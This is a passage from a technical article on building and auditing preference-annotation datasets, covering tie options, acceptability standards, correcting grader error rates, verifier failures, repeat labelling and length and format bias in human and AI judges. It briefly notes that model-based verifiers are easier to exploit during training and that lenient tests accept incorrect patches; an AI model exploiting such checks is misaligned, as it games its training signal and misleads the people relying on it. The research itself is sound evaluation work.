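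The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines build on these and add requirements for particular subjects. For programming tasks, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to check whether the code had enough comments and followed established coding styles. When annotators prefer one program to another, the rejected program may therefore have a bug or just too few comments. A written standard would specify in advance whether uncommented code is unacceptable or merely less desirable.

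Annotators also use the strength scale differently. Before filtering, agreement on direction and strength in HelpSteer2-Preference was moderate, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In HelpSteer3-Preference, labels from one annotation company cluster around "better" in either direction, while labels from another, which handled the multilingual tasks, cluster around no preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and produced smaller differences between responses. Either way, "slightly better" may not mean the same thing from both teams. Giving every team the same worked examples for each level would reduce differences caused by training, but not those caused by the prompts.

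### Forced choices, ties and "both bad"

HelpSteer2-Preference made annotators choose between two responses even when both seemed equally good, unless both were so bad that choosing was pointless. Wang and colleagues wanted annotators to commit to a choice and look closely at small differences. This partly worked, since 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings still showed a consistent preference, which the ratings alone would have missed.

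A forced choice also creates disagreement when two responses are equally good, because some annotators pick one, some pick the other, and the votes cancel out. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of the samples had an average preference that rounded to zero, and Wang and colleagues left them out of training as low-confidence data. Some of those pairs may have contained two good answers, which a study of acceptability needs. A few annotators wrote in their justifications that the responses were equal, although the form had made them choose.

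A tie option preserves these cases, but annotators may use it to avoid careful reading. It is also ambiguous when it covers both two good answers and two bad ones. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, used two separate options when experts compared language models trained on different data. "Tie" meant that both answers were of comparably high quality, and "Both Fail" meant that neither was adequate. In one comparison, 19.8% of judgments were ties and 14.4% were joint failures. A single "no preference" option would have combined these into 34.2% of judgments, more than two fifths of them failures.

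Extra options do not make the judgments reliable. The three experts often disagreed on individual prompts, with a kappa of 0.142 across the evaluation. Some of that disagreement may come from the subject, since they judged answers against a framework of Islamic ethics, theology and law.

The five-step procedure does not need a "both bad" button because step 2 already records whether each output passed, so the comparison needs only a tie option. Training methods that accept ties can use a tie between two acceptable outputs. If a method needs a winner, the team can ask annotators which output they lean toward after they call a tie.

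### One overall label or several dimensions

An overall label combines several judgments in some order of priority. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. A shared order helps annotators make the same trade-offs, but a developer with different priorities cannot recover the separate judgments from the label.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate acceptability from preference when judging mathematical proofs. Its benchmark, ProofRank, uses 382 competition problems, with language models rather than people as judges. The judge first checked that a proof reached the right final answer and gave a complete argument. The benchmark compared two models' proofs only when both were correct, and it reported separate results for conciseness, how little heavy calculation the proof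 needed, and how easy the argument was to follow.

The correctness check comes first because Petrov and colleagues found that models often wrote elegant-looking but wrong proofs when they failed to solve a problem. Without the check, weaker models would have earned credit for the simplicity of proofs that did not work.

The measure of conciseness shows how a vague quality can become a repeatable test. A language model shortens each proof $p$ as far as it can without changing the argument, giving a shorter version $\tilde{p}$. The benchmark then counts words and calculates

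$$C(p) = \frac{|p|}{|\tilde{p}|}$$

A higher value means that the proof contained more unnecessary text. Two proofs tie if their values differ by no more than 10% of the larger one. For example, if one proof shrinks from 600 words to 300 and another from 500 to 270, their values are 600/300 = 2.00 and 500/270 ≈ 1.85. These differ by about 7%, so the benchmark rates the proofs as equally concise, even though the first was 100 words longer before shortening.

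Although the most accurate models earned the highest rating on four of the five quality measures in the benchmark, most of the measures were only weakly correlated with accuracy. Correctness is therefore a poor substitute for the other judgments. Petrov and colleagues also note that, for most of the measures, people differ on whether more or less is better. An expert may want the shortest proof, while a student may need the steps that it leaves out. An annotation form can therefore ask which output is more concise and, separately, which one the annotator prefers. Together, the answers show whether this annotator likes concise writing.

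Labeling each dimension separately takes more time. An annotator who checks whether two outputs are acceptable, compares them on three qualities and chooses an overall winner gives six answers instead of one. Comparing style only when both outputs are acceptable also leaves fewer pairs, and those will tend to come from easier requests.

### Free-text reasons and fixed categories

A free-text reason can record something the form's designers did not expect, but it is slow to write and hard to count. Justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference averaged about 100 words. Annotators had little guidance on how to write them, and Wang and colleagues discarded the 7.6% that never stated which response was better. About half of the statements naming a winner contained the word "because", and the rest gave no explanation in the same sentence. HelpSteer3-Preference asked for only 10 to 50 words.

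Wang and colleagues counted the topics of the justifications in two ways. A search for common words linked to correctness, such as "accurate" and "wrong", matched 12.9% of them. A language model, giving a yes-or-no answer for each justification, classified 61.4% as discussing correctness or completeness. The figures for verbosity were 4.0% and 23.6%. The keyword search missed many cases because it used a short list of words.

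The language model's count has a different weakness, because a justification can discuss correctness without giving it as the reason for the choice. The photosynthesis justification, for example, mentions that both responses are correct, then explains that the winner has better style and formatting. A classifier could accurately label it as discussing correctness, and a developer might then file the pair under correctness instead of style.

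Fixed categories avoid this problem because annotators select the reason directly. A short list could contain correctness, style, caution and "other", with more specific choices under each, such as length or formatting under style. Annotators can answer quickly, and the results are easy to count. But a fixed list can hide unexpected reasons, and annotators may be tempted to pick the most respectable one. They should therefore be able to select several reasons, mark the main one, and add a sentence of explanation if they wish. The explanation is most useful when the annotator chooses "other" or prefers an output that failed the standard.

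### One winner or every acceptable reply

When there are more than two outputs, annotators can pick the best one or select every acceptable one. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) used the second method to check a benchmark that tests whether an AI assistant disregards a user's remembered preferences when they should not guide its answer.

In one of its examples, a user who loves very spicy food asks what to order at a noodle restaurant, but is sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The four candidate replies suggest a hot pot with extra chillies, a medium-spicy hot pot, a mild beef noodle soup, and checking whether the restaurant still delivers. The mild soup is clearly acceptable. Annotators could reasonably disagree about the medium-spicy hot pot, and a form that records only the best reply would not capture that disagreement.

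Two annotators judged 400 situations like this one and selected all the acceptable replies in each. They chose exactly the same set in 62.0% of situations. On individual replies they agreed 87.72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.728. The two figures are compatible, because matching on the full set requires agreement on four replies at once. If disagreements were independent, 87.72% agreement on each reply would produce identical sets in about 59% of situations:

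$$0.8772^4 \approx 0.59$$

Partial overlap was common too. The number of replies both annotators selected, divided by the number at least one selected, averaged 0.771. Reporting only agreement on full sets will make annotators look less reliable than they are, and adding more candidates will lower the figure further.

Lu and colleagues also kept "uncertain" separate from "none of these is acceptable". Only five situations had an uncertain label from either annotator. Both annotators found no acceptable reply in 20 situations, and at least one did so in 46. The researchers had rewritten 112 of the situations before the annotators saw them, so these figures describe a revised sample.

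When annotators select every acceptable reply, their selections do not rank those replies, and a reply they overlooked looks the same as one they rejected. Asking for a separate yes or no on each reply fixes the second problem but requires more clicks.

High agreement can also mislead when annotators accept nearly everything. The same two annotators judged whether the request in each of the 400 situations was natural and answerable. One rejected three situations and the other rejected six. They agreed 97.75% of the time, but kappa was −0.010 because they never rejected the same situation. A team whose outputs are mostly acceptable should therefore report agreement on failures as well as overall agreement.

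### When an expert writes the winning answer

Experts create some preference pairs by writing a better answer when they find a model's answer inadequate, rather than by comparing two existing answers. The expert's answer becomes the chosen output and the model's becomes the rejected one. If a team had experts write a replacement for every request, it would label all of its model outputs as rejected, including good ones.

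Sencar and colleagues built their training data largely this way, but they used an answer as the rejected side of a pair only if experts had marked it unacceptable. Seven experts labeled answers from three language models as great, acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers left out 303 prompts for which experts had supplied an alternative answer without marking any model's answer as unacceptable. In 91.0% of the resulting 5,386 pairs, an expert wrote the preferred answer. In the other 9.0%, an acceptable model answer is preferred to an unacceptable one.

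A rejection in this dataset means that an expert judged the answer inadequate under the chosen framework. Rejections cannot be used to estimate how often models fail, because the experts deliberately looked for questions that models answered badly. Rejections also do not show how strongly anyone would prefer the expert's answer to a merely acceptable model answer.

The winning answers may also share a recognisable style. Experts wrote most of them, and a language model then corrected their grammar, formatting and minor stylistic problems. A model trained on such pairs could learn to favour that style as well as the substance. Editing the failed answer just enough to make it acceptable would keep the two answers closer in style. The experts sometimes edited a model's answer instead of writing a new one. Pairs made entirely of model answers, like the 9.0%, also help because the winner and the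 loser have the same kind of author.

### Checking facts and running code

Step 2 depends on how well the annotator notices errors. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, using pairs of long factual answers based on the LongFact prompt set. They had a language model write two answers to each prompt, then inserted factual errors into one by hand, so they knew in advance which answer was more factual.

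Three non-expert annotators compared the answers and called a tie in 18% of judgments. In the rest, they favoured the more factual answer 76.83% of the time and the one with inserted errors 23.17% of the time. Some annotators probably missed the errors, while others may have noticed them and still preferred the writing. A separate factual check of each answer would distinguish the two cases.

Findeis and colleagues then gave tools to AI annotators, which are language models that compare answers. The fact-checking tool splits an answer into individual claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense by itself, and searches the web for support. With a simple instruction to pick the better answer, the tool raised agreement with the known answer from 63% to 81%. A more detailed instruction, which had the annotator write its own answer first, raised agreement almost as much without the tool, to 78%,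 and adding the tool raised it only to 80%.

Running code made a larger difference. On difficult programming problems, each pair contained a correct existing solution and a faulty one written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Without tools, AI annotators chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, worse than guessing. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the annotators favoured code resembling their own. With the detailed instruction, letting annotators run the programs raised the share of correct choices from 38% to 72%.

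The tools did not help on every task. On hard arithmetic problems, the detailed instruction alone did better than every version with tools. On simple programming tasks, where AI annotators were already over 97% accurate, tools reduced agreement by up to 9%. The researchers examined 30 cases that the tool-using annotators got wrong. In 9 of them, the annotator picked the wrong tool, for example by checking facts when the right choice was a refusal on safety grounds. In 18, the annotator was wrong both with and without tools.

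These gains apply to AI annotators. People may gain more or less, but they can use the same kinds of check. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, for example, encouraged internet searches but banned language models. Annotators should run these checks on each output before comparing the two, and save the search result or test log in the record. If a check later proves faulty, the team can correct the acceptability verdict and keep the preference.

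## Auditing a dataset for acceptable rejected options

Many preference datasets contain only a chosen and a rejected output for each request. To find out what share of the rejected outputs were acceptable, a developer has to grade a sample of them again and correct for the graders' mistakes.

### The procedure

1. Fix the acceptability standard for each type of task before grading starts.
2. Sample at random within strata, which are groups defined by task type and preference strength. If the dataset does not record strength, the gap between a reward model's scores for the two outputs is a rough substitute.
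3. Hide the original label and the other output in the pair. Put some chosen outputs in the same queue, because graders who know that every item lost may judge more harshly.
4. Mix in controls, which are outputs already known to be good or bad.
5. Have two graders judge each output alone, as acceptable, unacceptable or uncertain.
6. Send disagreements and uncertain cases to a third grader, who does not see the earlier verdicts.
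7. Correct the pass rate using the control results, and report it for each stratum.

Work that has passed a demanding check can serve as a good control, as merged human patches did in METR's study. A team can make a bad control by inserting an error into a good output.

The controls should go through every step, including the third grader, because the correction needs the error rates of the final verdict. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that look for defects in automated transaction systems, measured how many defect patterns a judge caught, but its correction needed the catch rate on individual turns of a conversation. The corrected figures were therefore reliable only to an order of magnitude.

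### A worked example

Suppose a team samples 400 rejected outputs and its graders pass 184 of them, or 46%. On the controls, the graders pass 90% of the good items and fail 85% of the bad ones. They have therefore probably passed some bad outputs among the 184 and failed some good ones among the other 216.

Let $s$ be the true acceptable share, $g$ the share of good items that pass and $b$ the share of bad items that fail. The expected pass rate $m$ is

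$$m = s\,g + (1 - s)(1 - b)$$

Solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{m + b - 1}{g + b - 1} = \frac{0.46 + 0.85 - 1}{0.90 + 0.85 - 1} = \frac{0.31}{0.75} \approx 0.41$$

About 165 of the 400 outputs are acceptable. The graders would pass about 149 of those and about 35 of the other 235, for a total of 184. The correction improves the estimate of the share of acceptable outputs, but it does not identify the roughly 35 that passed by mistake.

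This is the earlier calculation of a base rate from a rejection rate, using the pass rate instead. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders and shows that the raw pass rate is too high when few outputs are acceptable and too low when many are. With the error rates in this example, wrong passes and wrong rejections cancel out when 60% of the outputs are acceptable. If 80% were acceptable, the graders would pass only 75%.

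If the control rates are exactly right, the 95% interval for the corrected share runs from about 35% to 48%. But the team estimated those rates from a limited number of controls. Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in the variance:

$$\text{Var}(s) \approx \frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n} + (1-s)^2\,\dfrac{b(1-b)}{n_b} + s^2\,\dfrac{g(1-g)}{n_g}}{(g + b - 1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of sampled rejected outputs, and $n_b$ and $n_g$ are the numbers of bad and good controls. With 100 controls of each kind, the interval widens to about 32% to 50%. Grading more rejected outputs shrinks only the first term, so even an unlimited sample would leave a margin of about 6 points on either side.

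In this example, the bad controls add nearly three times as much variance as the good ones, so most extra controls should be bad ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about 10 of each kind and using the results to decide how to split the rest.

Errors inserted into the controls may be easier to spot than the errors models make on their own, and the interval does not account for this. If the graders catch only 75% of the bad outputs in the real sample, the corrected share falls from 41% to 32%.

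The formula also treats the 400 outputs as independent. If several answer the same request, they may pass or fail together, which would make the interval too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) faced this problem when it used an AI judge to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. It resampled whole papers with replacement 10,000 times. Each time, it also redrew the judge's two control rates to reflect the uncertainty from estimating them on 70 and 94 items. An audit can resample whole requests in the same way.

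### Mistakes that distort the result

Graders tend to repeat the original comparison when they see the winning output, and a visible label can sway their verdict. The controls will not reveal this bias if graders see the controls alone but the sampled outputs in pairs.

Graders' standards can also drift, so that after a week of excellent answers they may fail ones they would have passed on the first day. Spreading the controls across the grading period makes this visible. A 90% pass rate on good controls could be an average of 97% in the first week and 83% in the second, and a single correction would then be wrong for both weeks. Grading order should also be random, so that drift does not look like a difference between strata.

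Sometimes the team changes the standard on purpose. This is easier if the team has stored the graders' answers to specific questions as well as the final verdict. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, had a language model answer fixed questions, such as whether a request asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the response refuses. Hand-written rules then turned those answers into a verdict. Anyone can recompute the verdicts from the stored answers without running the model again. An audit built this way could apply a revised rule to old answers, but this would not correct answers that were wrong.

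A third mistake is to sample only close pairs, perhaps because they seem the likeliest place to find acceptable losers. Suppose half of the 400 outputs come from "slightly better" pairs and half from "much better" pairs:

| Preference strength | Outputs graded | Graders pass | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 200 | 60% | 60% |
| Much better | 200 | 32% | 23% |
| Both together | 400 | 46% | 41% |

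An audit of only the close pairs would give 60%. The 41% figure applies to the full dataset only if its pairs are also split evenly. If 70% of those pairs are "slightly better", weighting the strata accordingly gives about 49%.

The table applies the same control rates to both rows, which may be wrong, since graders may find errors harder to spot in some strata. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly shared rates can fail. Fiedler measured AI judges' reliability separately on two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions. For one judge in biology, the denominator of the correction, $g + b - 1$, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. At 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes an error of about 11 points in the corrected share.

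In one subject tested, using the same control rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. A team comparing strata therefore needs controls from each. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an estimation method with a stratified version for judges whose reliability varies across outputs.

### When a verifier can replace graders

A verifier can replace human graders when it can check everything in the standard and does well on the controls. An answer check may be enough for a mathematics problem that asks only for a number, but not if the standard also requires valid reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, notes that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is then a false positive (a bad output that passes).

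Even simple answer checks sometimes reject correct answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four checkers on correct answers rewritten without changing their meaning, such as by adding a full stop. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of one checker's failures, and a team could prevent most of these by cleaning up answers before checking them. The kinds of variation tested occur at different rates in real outputs, so the figures do not show how often each checker would fail in an audit.

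Xin's method is also an easy source of controls, because the rewriting guarantees that an answer is right or wrong. Changing correct answers by one produced known bad items, and three of the four checkers rejected them all. The fourth rejected every wrong answer when the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. It allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it treated 10,001 as equal to 10,000. Its overall false-positive rate of 16.0% does not show this threshold, so an audit of problems with large answers would need controls with large answers.

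The same checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten correct answers because it could not process them. An audit should have a person review these cases, since counting them as failures would understate the acceptable share.

Checking rejected answers a second time can recover acceptable ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) runs a fast rule-based checker first, then has a language model review only the answers it rejected. This helps find acceptable rejected outputs, but it misses wrong answers that pass the first check. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) also recommends combining rules with a model where rules alone miss too many correct answers, but warns that model-based verifiers are easier to exploit during training. That risk matters less in an audit, unless the outputs came from a model trained against the same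 verifier.

Software tests cover only the behaviour their writers thought to check, and they do not measure whether code is readable or follows a project's conventions. Xin cites a 2026 finding by Rajan that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified accept patches known to be incorrect. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that problem descriptions, merged code and tests in open-source projects do not always match, so a patch can do what was requested and still fail. It also says current models can help find these mismatches by inspecting the tests and patches in detail. For requests with quality requirements, a team can use tests to screen for faults and have people judge what the tests leave out.

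### AI graders need the same controls

Language models can grade thousands of outputs cheaply, but some pass nearly everything. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hid the problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a grader that passed everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

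In the worked example, a grader that passed 96% of good outputs and failed 25% of bad ones would pass about 84% of the 400, although only 41% are acceptable. The corrected figure would be right on average, but its margin of error would be about 17 points either way, even if the control rates were exact. If a grader passes everything, the correction can't work at all, because good and bad outputs pass at the same rate. In one batch described in *Catching One in Five*, the AI judge flagged no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23.

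Adding more AI graders helps only a little if they share a weakness. A majority vote of Jain and colleagues' 14 models caught 19.2% of invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four models marked it invalid caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Newer models may do better, but a team can find out only by testing them on known bad items from its own data.

The controls should vary in style as well as quality. If all the good controls are long and all the bad ones are short, a grader that only rewards length will look accurate. Including short good answers and long bad ones would reveal that it ignores quality. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested AI judges for 12 biases, including one related to length, and found that even strong judges were highly susceptible to several of them.

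AI graders can also give the same wrong verdict every time. Lyu and Rahmani cite a study of two AI judges whose repeated verdicts had a reliability above 0.95, even though the order of the responses strongly biased them. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that scoring each output in a separate prompt avoids the order problem, but it also cites two small judges that gave highly repeatable scores and agreed only weakly with people.

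An audit should also check missing verdicts, because they can cluster in one kind of request. Lyu and Rahmani's model gave no usable answer for 8 of 200 prompts, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm. Dropping them would have made the sample less representative of the requests where caution matters most.

### Repeat labelling

Regrading shows whether a rejected output was acceptable. To learn whether the annotator would reject it again, a team can show annotators the same pairs later with their earlier choices hidden.

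Repeat labels can separate the two populations that a 75% majority leaves mixed together. People with fixed tastes always repeat their choice. If each person instead picks the short answer three times out of four, two independent choices by the same person match only 62.5% of the time:

$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$$

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, and one response in each pair drew on stored personal information. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Ignoring ties, people would agree with themselves at that rate if they picked their usual favourite 80% of the time.

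When participants had first called a response "much better", they preferred it again in 73.9% of cases, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but the groups contain only 46 and 29 comparisons, so it could be due to chance. The form also allowed "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may have been changes to a tie rather than reversals.

In an audit, annotators should judge acceptability and choose a preferred output twice. If an annotator accepts both outputs each time and makes the same choice, the rejection probably reflects a stable taste in style or level of caution. If the annotator still accepts both but changes their choice, the preference is weak or absent. A change in the acceptability verdict suggests that the standard is unclear or that the annotator was careless, and someone has to read the output to find out which.

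Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They advise at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project. At that rate, an annotator who labels 200 items would see only 10 repeats, fewer than they advise. Even 20 repeats measure consistency only roughly, since an annotator who gives the same answer on 14 of them could have a true consistency rate from about 48% to 85%.

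Repeated ratings of the same content also show how arbitrary some ratings can be. In PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with ratings, one person scored the same exchange, "Hello" answered with a greeting and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone rated identical content at least 15 points apart. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. They selected these cases because the ratings differed, so the counts do not show how common the problem is.

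### Filtering inconsistent annotators

A team with consistency scores may want to remove the least consistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues applied such a filter to PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and it flipped 18.6% of majority harm labels. The filter also favoured higher harm ratings, because the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average.

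However, Ghafouri and colleagues based the inconsistency score on ratings of different prompts, not repeat ratings of the same prompt. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy, measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation in random groups of prompts rated by the same person. Someone who considers one privacy request harmless and another dangerous can therefore get a high inconsistency score, even if they would give the same ratings a week later. The filter may have removed people who drew careful distinctions along with people who answered at random. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves the reward model trained afterwards.

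In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested common annotator filters on two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers (people who answer without doing the task properly). The filters often removed honest annotators who disagreed with the others. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of annotators, but 15% to 19% were spammers, so filtering at that level left most of the spammers in place.

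Fleisig and colleagues found that most spammers answered much like everyone else, and that those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly instead of clicking at random. Such a spammer can look more consistent than an honest annotator. Asking annotators to label the same item twice protects honest dissenters better than filtering by agreement, because someone with an unusual but stable taste will pass. A team can catch people who always click the left-hand option by swapping the two outputs the second time.

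*NUTMEG* (2025) uses a statistical model to estimate separate answers for groups of annotators with different views while also looking for spam. In simulations, it recovered the minority's answers even though the minority provided only a quarter as much data as the majority. Its accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22% as the spam rate rose from zero to 25%. A team must also know which groups to look for, and some items may have too few minority annotators to tell disagreement from spam.

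An audit of acceptability can remove only the graders who repeatedly fail control items known to be good or bad, and keep those who merely have unusual preferences. The controls need clear answers, since a control about a contested question would penalise minority views. The team should then measure the remaining graders on new controls. If it reuses the controls that decided who stayed, some graders will look accurate because they were lucky, and the correction for grader error will be too small.

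## Finding how far style drives the labels

An audit can show that 41% of a dataset's rejected outputs were acceptable without showing why they lost. To find out how often style was the reason, researchers have studied why annotators disagreed on certain pairs. They have also run regressions on large numbers of votes to estimate how much correctness, length and format each add to an answer's chance of winning.

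### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreements in two datasets built mainly from real user requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could call a tie or rate one response slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers treated a 1-point gap between two responses' scores as a slight preference and a gap of 2 or more as a significant one. They also included the high-disagreement samples that the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out.

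The researchers counted a pair as disputed if its annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. This selected 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They examined 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. To check the list, three of the researchers then coded 50 more pairs from each dataset. They reached a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, counting only identical sets of causes as agreement.

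| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request, which the responses interpret differently | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity, or how much knowledge the response assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Claims about what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
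| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to a little over 160% because a disputed pair can have several causes, and the average pair had about 1.6. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. The responses differ in format as well as length.

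Zhang and colleagues report that over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear request. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator error. The last row of the table covers response errors, such as invented facts, that some annotators missed or considered less serious than others did. Refusals and safety account for much of the difference between the two datasets.

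These percentages cover only disputed pairs. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the disputed pairs in MultiPref, or about 15% of all its pairs, and in 44% of those in HelpSteer2, or about 11% of all its pairs. When every annotator notices that a response is wrong, they usually all reject it, so the pair never enters the sample. The 14% and 24% for errors are therefore a poor measure of how often annotators reject a response for being wrong. The sample also misses style preferences that all the annotators share.

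The conclusion about annotator error is less secure than the figures for length and format. None of the ten causes covers a misclick or a careless reading, and someone who examines a pair afterwards can nearly always find a difference in length or layout to explain a split vote. Slips alone could also produce a good deal of disagreement. If four annotators all preferred the same response but each recorded the wrong one 10% of the time, about 34% of pairs would have at least one dissenting vote:

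$$1 - (0.9^4 + 0.1^4) \approx 0.34$$

Repeat labels on the disputed pairs would show how many of the dissenters had a stable taste.

### Reward models on disputed pairs

If annotators split evenly between two responses, a reward model should give them nearly equal scores. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. They trained one version on the majority vote for each pair and another on every individual vote, including dissenting ones.

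Both versions gave disputed pairs score gaps much like those of agreed pairs. The researchers tested whether a small gap could identify a disputed pair, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.438 and 0.489, slightly worse than guessing, and two larger public reward models scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref. Reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response did better.

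The models were also too confident about ties. When most annotators in MultiPref called a tie, the model trained on majority votes assigned its favoured response a 66% chance of winning on average, compared with 79% when annotators agreed on which response was better.

A language model judge had the same problem on MultiPref, naming a winner in 73.8% of disputed pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. It named winners less often on HelpSteer2, in 57.3% of disputed pairs and 64.6% of agreed ones. Training on such scores may therefore push a model towards long answers as strongly when half the annotators wanted a short one as when they all wanted a long one.

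### Separating correctness from length

To measure how much style affects the labels, a team needs pairs in which correctness and style do not always go together. Suppose the team uses a verifier to find pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and people choose the right answer 92% of the time when it is longer and 68% of the time when it is shorter. These figures are invented, but two such rates are enough to calculate separate weights for correctness and length.

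The method is logistic regression, which uses the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model. It predicts the log-odds of a win, which is the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{1 - P(A \text{ beats } B)} = w_c\,\Delta_{\text{correct}} + w_s\,\Delta_{\text{length}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Similarly, $\Delta_{\text{length}}$ is 1 if A is longer, −1 if B is longer, and 0 if they are equally long. If A is the right answer, the two observed rates give

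$$w_c + w_s = \log\frac{0.92}{0.08} \approx 2.44$$

$$w_c - w_s = \log\frac{0.68}{0.32} \approx 0.75$$

Adding the equations and halving the result gives a correctness weight of about 1.60. Subtracting them and halving gives a length weight of about 0.84. The model can now predict results for kinds of pair that the team did not observe:

| Pair | Log-odds | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer is longer | 2.44 | Right answer wins 92% |
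| Answers are equally long | 1.60 | Right answer wins 83% |
| Right answer is shorter | 0.75 | Right answer wins 68% |
| Both answers are right | 0.84 | Longer answer wins 70% |

Every rejected answer in the last row is correct, as in the boiling-water pair. Length also affects pairs in which one answer is wrong. The wrong answer wins 17% of the time when the two are equally long and 32% when it is longer.

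Leaving out either variable distorts the weight of the other. Suppose the right answer is the longer one in 80% of the team's pairs. Right answers then win 87% of the time, and a regression on correctness alone gives correctness a weight of 1.92 instead of 1.60. Longer answers win 80% of the time, and a regression on length alone gives length a weight of 1.39 instead of 0.84. If the right answer were always longer, the team could not separate the two weights.

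The team also needs enough pairs to estimate the length weight precisely. With 100 pairs of each kind, the 95% interval for that weight runs from about 0.43 to 1.26, so the predicted win rate for the longer of two correct answers could be from 60% to 78%. Pairs with a short correct answer and a long wrong one may be scarce, so the team may have to search for them or write some.

Two observed rates determine two weights exactly, so no data are left to test the model. The model assumes that length matters as much between two correct answers as between a correct one and a wrong one. People may care more or less about style once they believe both answers are correct. The team can check by collecting votes on pairs of correct answers. If the longer answer wins 85% of those instead of 70%, the regression needs an extra term for the combination of correctness and length.

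Such combinations seem to matter in real preference data. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four extra measurements for each response in HH-RLHF, including its length and its similarity to the request. The best of the ten models reached an AUROC of 0.84 at predicting the preferred response with these measurements, while none reached 0.74 without them. Each measurement had a weak effect on its own, but their interactions influenced what the models learned.

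### Length and format in real votes

Human votes tend to favour longer and more heavily formatted answers. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared winning and losing answers in 49,865 votes from the public Chatbot Arena. Winners averaged 192 words and losers 160. Lists appeared in 39% of winners and 32% of losers, and bold text appeared in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers.

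The gaps were wider when GPT-4 was the judge. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the answers it preferred averaged 325 words and those it rejected averaged 239. Bold text appeared in 43% of the preferred answers and 17% of the rejected ones. These comparisons do not control for correctness.

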